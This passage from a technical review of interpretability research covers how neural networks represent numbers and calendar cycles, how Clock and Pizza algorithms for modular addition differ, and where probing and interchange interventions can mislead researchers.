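sine of the sum: (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.

The result is (0, 1), which lies at 90°, the position of 3. Ordinary attention can perform the multiplication, because it multiplies a vector from one position by a weight that can depend on the token at another.

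The Pizza never multiplies the two inputs. It averages their vectors, which gives (x, y) = (−0.183, −0.183), a point at 225°. All pairs that add up to 3 have averages on the same line through the centre, at 45° or 225°, and each other answer has its own line. The network has to find the line while ignoring which side of the centre the point is on, then double the angle. Absolute values can do both:

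α = |x| − |y|

β = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2.

Here α = 0 and β = 0.366/√2 = 0.26, so the result (0, 0.26) also points to 3. The method works because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. A ReLU network can easily compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The Pizza's result points in the right direction, but its length depends on how far apart the two inputs are:

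| Sum modulo 12 | Clock result | Average of the two vectors | Pizza result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 = 3 | (0, 1) | (0.68, 0.68) | (0, 0.97) |
| 10 + 5 = 3 | (0, 1) | (−0.18, −0.18) | (0, 0.26) |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 9 + 3 = 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Opposite numbers cancel. There are six such pairs on a twelve-hour clock, with six different answers, and all six have the same average, so this circle can't distinguish them. In general, the Clock's score for c is cos w(a + b − c), and the Pizza's is approximately

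|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

In trained networks, the Pizza algorithm is spread across many neurons. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied two-layer networks that add the embeddings. Each neuron responds to one frequency, with an angular offset φ, and its output weights follow a wave with the offset 2φ, which doubles the angle. A single neuron gives a noisy answer, but the offsets are spread evenly around the circle, so most of the noise cancels across neurons. The random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron learns.

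Zhong and colleagues tested the two formulas by editing the embedding tables. When they kept only one circle, the network with constant attention still solved 32.8% of sums, and the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network's accuracy dropped to zero at certain differences between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts for numbers that are nearly opposite on the circle. Under the same edit, the accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on the difference. This is strong evidence that the first network computes with the circles, because editing its table produced the specific errors that the Pizza formula predicts.

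Using several circles fixes most of these errors, since numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Three circles were enough for 99.7% accuracy. Three further circles in the table added only the last 0.3 percentage points, although they place formerly opposite numbers close together, which seems suited to correcting the Pizza's weakness. Removing such a circle did more damage early in training, so Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles are left over from a stage when the network needed them.

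### Telling the two apart

Both kinds of network have circular embeddings and near-perfect accuracy, so Zhong and colleagues needed measurements that depend on the computation. They proposed two.

Gradient symmetry compares how a score responds to small changes in each input's embedding. If a network combines the embeddings only by adding them, the same small change to either one affects the score equally, so the two gradients are identical and their cosine is 1. In the Clock formula, the gradient for each input depends on the other input, and the cosine between the gradients for a and b is cos w(a − b), which averages to zero over all pairs.

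Distance irrelevance measures how little the score of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b. It is the average standard deviation of that score among pairs (a, b) with the same difference, divided by the score's standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference determines the score, as in the Pizza algorithm, and a value near 1 means the difference hardly matters.

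| | Gradient symmetry | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The network with constant attention closely matches the Pizza algorithm. The other network is clearly different, but its gradient symmetry is 0.33, well above a pure Clock's value of zero.

Zhong and colleagues then blended the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the trained networks' measurements switched from Pizza-like to Clock-like, and wider networks needed a larger share before they switched. The architecture did not fully determine the outcome, since a very wide transformer with ordinary attention also met their definition of a Pizza after several attempts.

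Many networks did not form clean circles. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' successful one-layer transformers passed their strict test for circular embeddings, and the share was 12% or less among deeper ones, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Some of the others had embeddings along a line or a looping curve. Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms of these networks.

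A circle can also be present but hidden by the order in which a researcher lists the numbers. Earlier work on modular multiplication found Fourier power at all frequencies, rather than at only a few as for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the order. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵ = 5. Multiplication is therefore addition on a circle when the numbers are listed by exponent. A Fourier analysis in the usual order spreads that circle over many frequencies.

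### Are they really two algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one general strategy. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers close together on its circle, and a few frequencies together single out one number. The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from 0 to 90 by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. Across many architectures, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

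Two networks could follow this strategy and still differ in how they combine the inputs a and b. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (December 2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argued that networks with constant and ordinary attention also mostly combine them in the same way. They grouped the neurons of the first hidden layer by the frequency they respond to, and recorded the inputs to each group for all 59² sums. Each sum is then a point, and the shape of the cloud of points shows how the network combined a and b.

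Earlier work had found that the input to such a neuron is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are the neuron's offsets for the two inputs. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the group depends only on the sum of the two embedding vectors, and the cloud is a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If the offsets are unrelated, the group keeps both positions separately and the cloud is a torus, the surface of a ring, in four dimensions. A completed Clock would give a circle, because only a + b would matter. The formula excludes this case, so the question is whether it describes the trained networks.

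Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock and found that its points formed the Pizza's disc, with over 99% of their variance in two dimensions. They also trained more than 700 networks and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. Under both kinds of attention, these were usually inputs with a and b close together on the circle, as expected if the offsets are equal. For networks with one to three layers, they counted the holes in the point clouds. A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed void. The first layers mostly gave discs under both kinds of attention, and circles appeared in later layers.

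This is good evidence against a complete Clock in the first hidden layer of these networks, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of network are the same. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the two diagnostics, neither always separated networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention, but the distributions of gradient symmetry still differed strongly. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also contained a term in a + b, which requires multiplication, so attention performed a small part of the Clock computation. The study compared shapes but did not intervene on them.

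Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also say that all their networks approximate one map, from a torus of input pairs to a circle of answers. Any network that solves the task with circles has to approximate this map, because it is modular addition written in angles, but the algorithms can differ in the steps between inputs and answers. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus in the first layer. Their activations hardly depended on the distance between the inputs, so they avoided the Pizza algorithm's problem with opposite numbers.

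Networks can place the numbers on the same kind of circle and process them differently, so a plot of the embeddings cannot show which algorithm a network uses. This original conclusion still holds, although the contrast between disc and torus now supports it better than the contrast between the two kinds of attention. The same caution applies to large language models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B uses several circles to add numbers.

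### Embeddings that recover hidden variables

In modular addition, pairs of tokens carry no information. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) used a task closer to language, in which pairs are informative. The training text consisted of groups of three tokens in random order. Each group described a cause and two effects, each either plus or minus, and each effect matched the cause with probability p. There were three sets of variables, with p = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each set had six tokens of its own, one for each value of each variable. The models learned only to predict the next token, and nothing in the text labelled the variables.

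Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. In the embedding tables, a token's vector was close to the sum of a large part for its variable and a smaller part for its value. The two values of an effect were further apart when p was higher, and the distance between values was different for the cause than for the effects.

The table thus encodes the variables of the process that generated the text. Co-occurrence could explain much of this, because two values of the same variable never appear in the same group. With p = 0.9, an effect matches the cause in 90% of groups and the other effect in 82%, so the pair counts even distinguish the cause from its effects.

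Interventions after the embedding table indicate that the models use this information. In each model, only one attention layer contributed significantly, and it roughly averaged the vectors of the tokens seen so far. Replacing its output with the output from a run with different evidence moved the predictions much of the way towards that run's predictions. The rest of the difference came through the part of the residual stream that bypasses attention.

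A stricter test changed the model's estimate of the cause directly. After attention, one direction in the residual stream indicated whether the effects seen so far favoured plus or minus. If the model uses this direction as an estimate of the cause, pushing the vector along it should change the predictions for both the cause and the unseen effect, in the proportion that Bayes' rule requires:

2 P(effect is plus) − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2 P(cause is plus) − 1).

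With p = 0.9, raising the probability that the cause is plus from 0.5 to 0.9 should raise the probability that the effect is plus from 0.5 to 0.82. The models' predictions followed this relation across the range of pushes, most closely for p = 0.9. For one set of variables in each model, training never included predicting the cause after both effects. The models still predicted it far better than a random baseline, but when the two effects agreed, the models' confidence rose less than Bayes' rule requires.

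These tests show that the models use the estimate in the residual stream. Attention mostly averages the embeddings, so the estimate probably comes from the value part of each token's vector. However, Mohammadpour and Franke did not edit the embedding table. A direct test would reverse the value part of one token's row and check whether the model treats a plus as a minus.

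## Number embeddings under controlled training: visible structure and usable structure

Small networks trained on modular addition learn periodic number embeddings, and so do language models, which train mostly on ordinary text. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied Fourier analysis to the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 520 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL. They found sharp peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with a period of 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it carries information about the last digit. A wave with a period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

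To find out whether the model uses such waves, they fine-tuned it to add numbers up to 260, which it did with 99.7% accuracy, and then filtered waves out of the layers' outputs. Removing the fast waves from the attention outputs lowered accuracy to 78% and caused errors smaller than 6. Removing the slow waves from the feedforward outputs lowered accuracy to 36%, and the errors were typically 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. The model apparently estimates the size of the sum with slow waves and determines the last digit with fast ones.

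These filters acted on the layers' outputs, not on the embedding table. To test the table, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on addition from random starting weights, and it reached only 54% accuracy. When they gave the same untrained network the pretrained GPT-2's embedding table and kept that table fixed during training, it reached 100% in all five runs.

So the pretrained table contains something that new layers can learn to use for addition. The experiment doesn't show that the peaks are responsible, because the table also encodes each number's rough size, and the experiment didn't include a table with the peaks removed.

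### The same peaks in very different models

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in almost everything they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other designs, and GloVe vectors. The peaks appear even without a model, in a plain list of how often each number occurs in the training text. The counts presumably jump at regular intervals because people write round numbers more often than others.

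Fu and colleagues asked what else distinguishes the embeddings of a capable model, since a list of counts can't do arithmetic. They trained several models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, using a tokenizer that gives every number from 0 to 999 its own token. They then fitted a linear probe to predict a number's last digit from its vector and tested it on held-out numbers.

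They report the probe's success as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing. With T equally common classes,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

usually given as a percentage. For the last digit, T is 10 and guessing gives an accuracy of 10%, so κ is 0 at 10% accuracy and 100 at perfect accuracy. The transformer scored 85, which means that the probe got about 87% of the digits right. The raw counts scored at chance, and so did an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Yet the LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's.

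The two models differed in more than architecture. The transformer was trained with the Muon optimiser and the LSTM with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The LSTM also had only about half as many parameters outside the embedding table. But a transformer trained with AdamW still scored 72, and an LSTM with 4 layers instead of 12 did no better.

### Why a peak is not enough

Sort the numbers into ten classes by last digit. The between-class variance measures how far apart the averages of the ten classes are, and the within-class variance measures how widely the members of each class scatter around their own average. Fu and colleagues proved that for N numbers,

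total power at period 10 and its harmonics = N × between-class variance,

where the harmonics are the faster waves that also repeat every ten numbers, such as those with periods of 5 and 2. The Fourier power therefore depends only on the class averages, while a probe also has to cope with the scatter.

Their theorem has two parts. The first is that power at these periods is necessary. If it is zero, all ten averages coincide, and they conclude that no linear probe can beat chance. That conclusion is slightly too strong. If the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 lie at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 lie at 1, 1 and −2, both averages are zero, but a cutoff at zero still classifies four of the six correctly. Equal averages do rule out a linear probe that classifies every number correctly, because perfectly separated classes must have different averages.

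The second part is that power is not sufficient. However large it is, there are embeddings with that much power on which every linear probe stays as close to chance as one likes. The proof builds them from a one-dimensional formula. For the numbers from 0 to 99, let r be the last digit and m the tens digit, and set

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

With A = 1, the class averages are one unit apart, and their variance is (10² − 1)/12 = 8.25 for any B. The tens digit adds variance only within the classes, in the amount of 8.25 B².

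| B | Between-class variance | Within-class variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.25 | 0.000825 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 8.25 | 8.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.25 | 825 | 0.01 |

The power at period 10 and its harmonics is 100 × 8.25 = 825 in every row. When B = 0.01, the embeddings of numbers ending in 3 all lie between 3 and 3.09, and a linear probe can get every last digit right. When B = 10, e(n) = n, so the last digits cycle from 0 to 9 along the line. A linear probe can only cut a line into ten intervals and assign one digit to each. It gets one number right in each block of ten, plus at most one more at each of the nine cuts, for a maximum accuracy of 19%, or 10.9% with a thousand numbers.

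At B = 10, this example has power at period 10 but no visible peak, because the neighbouring frequencies are just as strong. Random noise better illustrates a visible peak that a linear probe can barely use. Suppose the embedding of each number from 0 to 999 is its last digit plus noise with ten times the variance of the digits. The peak at period 10 is then about 30 times as high as the background, but the best linear probe gets only about 14% of the digits right. Fourier analysis combines the hundred numbers that share each last digit, so their noise largely cancels out, whereas the probe classifies each number on its own.

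Real embeddings have many dimensions, and the probe can use the direction with the best ratio. Suppose the within-class variance is 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another. If the class averages have a variance of 8.25, the ratio is about 0.08 when they are spread along the first axis and 825 when they are spread along the second. The Fourier power is the same in both cases because it is summed over all the axes. In the LSTM, the periodic signal lay mostly in directions with high within-class variance, and the best ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

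### What the text has to contain

Fu and colleagues then looked for the source of the usable structure by changing what the transformer could learn from. In one version of the text, they replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of numbers from other documents, which kept the number sequences realistic but broke their connection with the surrounding words. In another, they replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is. Separately, they kept the original text but limited how many tokens, or how many numbers, the model could use together.

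| Training condition | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers together | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers together | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number at a time | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled by frequency | chance |

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained after all of these changes. In the resampled text, all numbers appear in the same contexts on average and only their frequencies differ, so frequency alone is enough to produce the peaks. To group numbers by last digit, a model needs information about which words and which other numbers each number appears with. The words seem to matter more, since a model trained without two numbers ever appearing together did better than one trained on realistic sequences of numbers placed in the wrong texts.

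Word2vec trained on the same 10 billion tokens scored 29.3, well below the 45.0 of the transformer that was given one number at a time. The transformer therefore extracts more from the contexts of single numbers than word2vec does.

A low score on a linear probe is weak evidence that the embeddings lack the information, because the score also depends on the form of the probe. For the remainder after division by 5, the transformer scored only 63.5, although the last digit determines that remainder. Converting the last-digit probe's answers into remainders would give a score of at least 84. A five-class linear probe does worse because it has to put 3 and 8 in the same class, and their vectors may lie far apart.

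Scores for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 were near chance in the 300-million-parameter models. But in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, they were 99 for 3, 84 for 7 and 92 for 9. Scores for 2, 5 and 10 were close to 100 in all eight published models that Fu and colleagues tested, the smallest of which was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters.

### Architecture and optimiser

The design of the network matters even when the training text is the same. Adding residual connections to the LSTM, so that each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, raised its last-digit score from chance to 39 and its odd–even score to 85. The periodic signal became stronger relative to the scatter. This suggests that the original LSTM failed because of how information and gradients pass through its layers, not because it lacked capacity.

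The choice of optimiser had a smaller effect, in a direction that depended on the architecture:

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 replace ordinary attention with a running summary of the text. In all the Muon runs, AdamW still updated the embedding tables, at the same learning rate as in the other runs. Muon can only have affected the tables indirectly, by changing how the layers learned and therefore the gradients that reached the embeddings.

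### Learning from addition alone

Number embeddings can also acquire this structure without ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights only on addition problems. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the embeddings developed peaks at the usual periods, and the probes for 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect with both optimisers. When every number and sum fitted into a single token, the peaks varied from run to run and the probes stayed near chance.

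The difference arises because the tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits. In 123,456 + 789,987, the last groups add up to 456 + 987 = 1,443, so the model has to write 443 and carry 1. The first groups then give 123 + 789 + 1 = 913. Each token of the answer is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, and its last digit depends only on the last digits of the parts and the carry. When each number is a single token, the sums are not reduced modulo 1,000, and nothing in the training sequences favours a period of 10 over any other.

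Changing the number base changes the periods. After training on six-digit addition in base 15, probes perfectly recovered remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15, but training in base 16 gave no usable remainders. Fu and colleagues explain this by the Chinese remainder theorem. Addition modulo 10 splits into independent problems modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and 5, but addition modulo 16 doesn't split this way. This can't be the full explanation, because in base 16 the parity of a sum still depends only on the parity of the numbers added.

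In one of the single-token runs with AdamW, the model did learn to add numbers it had not trained on, although the probes scored near chance. A network can evidently add without grouping its number embeddings by last digit. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, report a similar result for a full-size language model. They built a probe based on sine and cosine waves that read a number's exact value from its embedding almost perfectly in most of the models they studied. The probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings hardly show the wave pattern, but that model got only 0.05% of additions wrong.

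### From a successful probe to use

Structure that a linear probe can use may still play no part in the model's own computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require.

Fu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that models use the last-digit groups. The model trained on the original text learned six- and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on resampled numbers. But resampling removed nearly all the information the text contained about numbers, including their size, so the slower learning can't be attributed to the missing last-digit groups.

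Editing the embeddings is a more direct test. In Llama 3 1B, the probe that Kadlčík and colleagues designed misread only four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. They adjusted those four vectors until the probe read them correctly, without changing the rest of the model. The error rate on problems involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. This suggests that the layers rely on the wave pattern, though the test covers only four tokens of one model.

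Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, applied the idea inside a model's layers. When the model was about to give a wrong answer, they mixed its internal vector with one that their probe decoded as the right answer. At the best layer and mixing strength, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Later layers can therefore use numbers written in this format, but because the researchers supplied the answer, the test provides little evidence about how the model would have calculated it.

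A small model trained on a harder arithmetic task shows that probes can lead to badly wrong conclusions. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained ten-layer transformers to return the digit at position D when a number N is written in base B. For example, 255 in base 16 has the digit 15 in both positions. The answer is the remainder when N/Bᴰ, rounded down, is divided by B, so a natural method is to compute Bᴰ, then the quotient, then the remainder. The models answered correctly for 99.8% of unseen combinations of number and base.

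Linear probes seemed to show that the model used this method. Probes on the vector at the position of D recovered Bᴰ almost exactly in the earliest layer and explained 96% of the variance in the quotient N/Bᴰ at layer 2. Predicting the quotient directly from N, B and D explained only 50%.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the answer positions take from that vector. They ran the model on one prompt, but replaced what attention carried from the D position to the answer with what it would have carried in a second prompt. Using a second prompt with a different N or B never changed the answer, as it should have if the quotient travelled along this route. When the second prompt had a different D, the model gave that prompt's answer 99.8% of the time. The route therefore carries the requested position and nothing about N or B that affects the answer, even though a probe can find the quotient at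 the D position.

A further search suggested that the model mostly carries information about N, B and D separately and combines it only where it produces the answer. The model could still use the quotient there. The probes also recovered much of the quotient from networks with random weights, so some of their success came from the way even an untrained network mixes its inputs.

### Working parts that take up little variance

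Researchers with no particular property to probe for often start with the largest patterns in the vectors, which assumes that important information accounts for much of the variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this assumption in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to compute two unrelated features equally well.

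*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment in which a network took a list of 32 zeros and ones and produced two outputs. One gave the value of a single entry, which is easy. The other gave whether the sum of four different entries was odd, which is hard because changing any one of them flips the answer. The network learned to do both perfectly on new inputs, and both answers were read from the last hidden layer by a simple linear readout. Yet the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%.

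A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy answer, and no trace of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network still got every easy answer right but did no better than chance on the hard ones. It needed at least four components to beat chance on them. The hard answer's signal was small, but it controlled that answer. Pushing the hidden vector along the direction for either answer flipped that answer and left the other unchanged, and the hard answer needed a smaller push.

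Comparing tables of distances has the same weakness, because large differences dominate the distances. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could even look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy ones.

The gap exists partly because the network learns the easy answer first. Training the hard answer first narrowed it. There are also more ways to compute a hard answer. To tell whether exactly one of two entries is 1, a network can compute "at least one, but not both", or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods leave different patterns in the hidden vectors, and looking only for the final answer misses the intermediate steps. The gap disappeared when the researchers counted every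 pattern in the four relevant entries and also trained the hard answer first.

The bias towards easy features sometimes reverses, so one can't simply correct for it. In some image networks that classified an object's colour, texture and shape, shape accounted for most of the variance, although the networks learned it last. A feature's share of the variance also depends on how common it is in the training data and where it comes in the output.

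### Computing with encrypted values

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how much representation and computation can differ in principle. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces another encrypted value, which decrypts to the result of the same step on the original data.

A toy version of the scheme that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 encrypts single bits. The key is a secret odd number, say 101. The scheme encrypts a bit by adding a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. The bit 1 could become 1 + 6 + 47 × 101 = 4,754 or 1 + 10 + 82 × 101 = 8,293. To decrypt a value, the scheme takes its remainder after division by 101, which is odd if the bit was 1 and even if it was 0. The remainders here are 7 and 11, so both values decrypt to 1, even though 4,754 is even and 8,293 is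 odd.

Adding the encrypted values gives 13,047, whose remainder is 18. This is even, so the sum decrypts to 0, the correct result of 1 + 1 modulo 2. Multiplying the encrypted values gives 39,424,922, whose remainder is 77. This is odd, so the product decrypts to 1, the correct result of 1 × 1. Addition and multiplication of bits are enough to build any computation, as long as the random parts stay small enough to keep the remainders correct. Full schemes have ways of ensuring this.

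Someone who saw only the encrypted values would find no clusters, no direction for the bit and no similarity between two encryptions of the same input. Yet the values would contain all the information, and the calculation would run on them step by step, so orderly computation does not require orderly geometry.

Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suspect that similar practical limits push trained networks towards simpler formats. That would help explain why separately trained networks often develop similar representations. A less encouraging possibility is that the networks share mainly the easiest features, which dominate the comparison whether or not they matter most.

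Lampinen and colleagues doubt that studying representations can give a complete account of a system when nobody knows in advance which features to look for. They warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers study the signals that are easiest to detect and neglect others that matter just as much. They don't conclude that such analysis is useless. In their own example, the easy feature that stood out in every plot did control one of the network's outputs.

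Interventions only partly solve this, because researchers usually choose what to change by looking at components, clusters or probes. A strong intervention on one mechanism can also hide a second mechanism that contributes to the same answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing what the system can do as completely as possible, then checking which of those abilities the known features account for. In the network with two outputs, that check would reveal the gap, because the top two components account for every easy answer and none of the hard ones.

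## Interventions inside language models: does the model compute with the shape?

The most common way to test whether a language model uses a shape is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, replaces only the part of a vector that carries the shape in one run with the same part from the other, and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts.

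### Swapping one part of a vector

Consider the prompts "one month after July" and "three months after January". A simple algorithm for such questions has three variables: the starting month, the offset and the answer. If the model runs on the first prompt but receives one variable from the second, the algorithm predicts a different result for each variable:

| Variable copied from "three months after January" | Question the model should now answer | Predicted answer |
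|---|---|---|
| None | One month after July | August |
| Starting month | One month after January | February |
| Offset | Three months after July | October |
| Answer | Three months after January | April |

Copying a whole vector moves everything in it at once. To copy a single variable, the experimenter needs to know which directions hold it. Let the columns of a matrix R be perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, and let h and h₂ be the vectors from the first and second prompts. The altered vector is

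h′ = h + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh),

which takes its coordinates along R from h₂ and keeps the rest of h. With R as the single direction (1, 0), h = (2, 5) and h₂ = (−1, 3), the result is (−1, 5).

Distributed alignment search keeps the model's weights fixed and trains R until the swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. The score is the percentage of new prompt pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

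### What a subspace search can wrongly find

The search trains R to produce the result that later counts as evidence, so a high score may come from the flexibility of the search. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the extreme case, where the search may apply any reversible function to the vectors before swapping, it can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The proof rests on fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different vectors and that in every layer some vector leads to each possible output. A flexible enough function can in effect identify both inputs from their vectors, work out the algorithm's answer itself, and pick a vector that makes the network produce it.

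Their experiments included sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A non-linear search scored 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Its score was low when the test sentences used names absent from its training data, so testing on new material reveals some of these false matches. The scores of a search restricted to rotations followed the model's progress more closely and were nearly perfect only at the end of the model's training.

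Most studies make this restriction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends it in part by noting that nobody had found a pretrained language model that uses a variable stored in a non-linear form. This is only moderate support, because researchers have mostly searched with linear methods.

Linear searches can go wrong too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) described an illusion in which the search finds a combination of two directions. One differs between prompts but doesn't affect the output, and the other affects the output but is normally inactive. Swapping activations along the combination then changes the output through a route the model never uses on its own. Wu and colleagues replied that using a normally inactive direction is not in itself a fault.

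Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found a related problem that needs no inactive direction. Suppose a vector's first coordinate is −2 if the subject of the sentence is a man and 2 if it is a woman, and later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and later layers use it to choose between "is" and "are". "The man" is then (−2, −1) and "the woman" is (2, −1). Swapping along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 from the sentence about the woman into the one about the man gives

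(−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1),

and the model continues "the man" with "are". The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the number of the verb, although the model never uses gender for this. The researchers found such false features in real language models, both in grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

A high swap score is therefore necessary but not sufficient evidence for an algorithm. The evidence is more convincing if the same directions also predict the results of experiments that were not used in the search.

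### Circles of days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, tested whether language models use circular representations of days and months. They first found these circles in GPT-2 and the open model Mistral 7B by grouping sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions. They then gave the models prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is".

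| Model | Weekday questions correct (of 49) | Month questions correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

GPT-2 has both circles, yet its scores are about what guessing would give.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues intervened on the vectors at the token for the starting day or month. They reduced these vectors to five principal components and trained a linear probe to map them onto a circle, with the days 360°/7 ≈ 51° apart. They then moved the point for one day to the position of another, and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts, because other directions might still encode the original day.

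In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole vector from a prompt with the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored an average of 2.58 higher than the original, and a gap of that size makes it 13 times as likely. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

The plane from the sparse autoencoder gave a similar result at layer 8 (−2.01). It also had an effect two layers earlier (−2.32), where the probe trained at layer 8 had almost none. The autoencoder was trained on general text, not on these questions, so its plane is less likely to be an artefact of fitting the task.

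These results are good evidence that later layers get the day from its position on the circle. They don't show that the layers compute the answer by moving around the circle, because the seven positions could simply serve as seven labels. Engels and colleagues also moved the vector to many other points in the plane, and at layer 5 of Mistral the predicted day depended mainly on the angle. But any method that assigns each point to the nearest label would produce much the same pattern.

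Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the weekday's vector round the circle in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Part of this pattern came from the scores of the weekday names, but a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those names.

Engels and colleagues had suggested that the gaps might represent time of day, because "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases with no connection to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

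They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" to test whether the small shifts affect the predicted hour. Moving the vector halfway to a neighbouring day changed the prediction by about a minute at most. Moving it equally far along a direction outside the circle, computed from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore uses a direction for time of day, but it lies almost entirely outside the plane of the weekdays.

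In earlier work, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the vector round the circle at layer 28, close to the output, and found that the probabilities changed smoothly from one day to the next instead of forming a staircase. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the late layer, where changes in the vector affect the scores almost directly. The staircase is indirect evidence that the model treats weekdays as separate states, since it shows only that small changes in the vector have little effect. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not apply to a continuous quantity such as colour.

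### Vector addition, number helices and character counts

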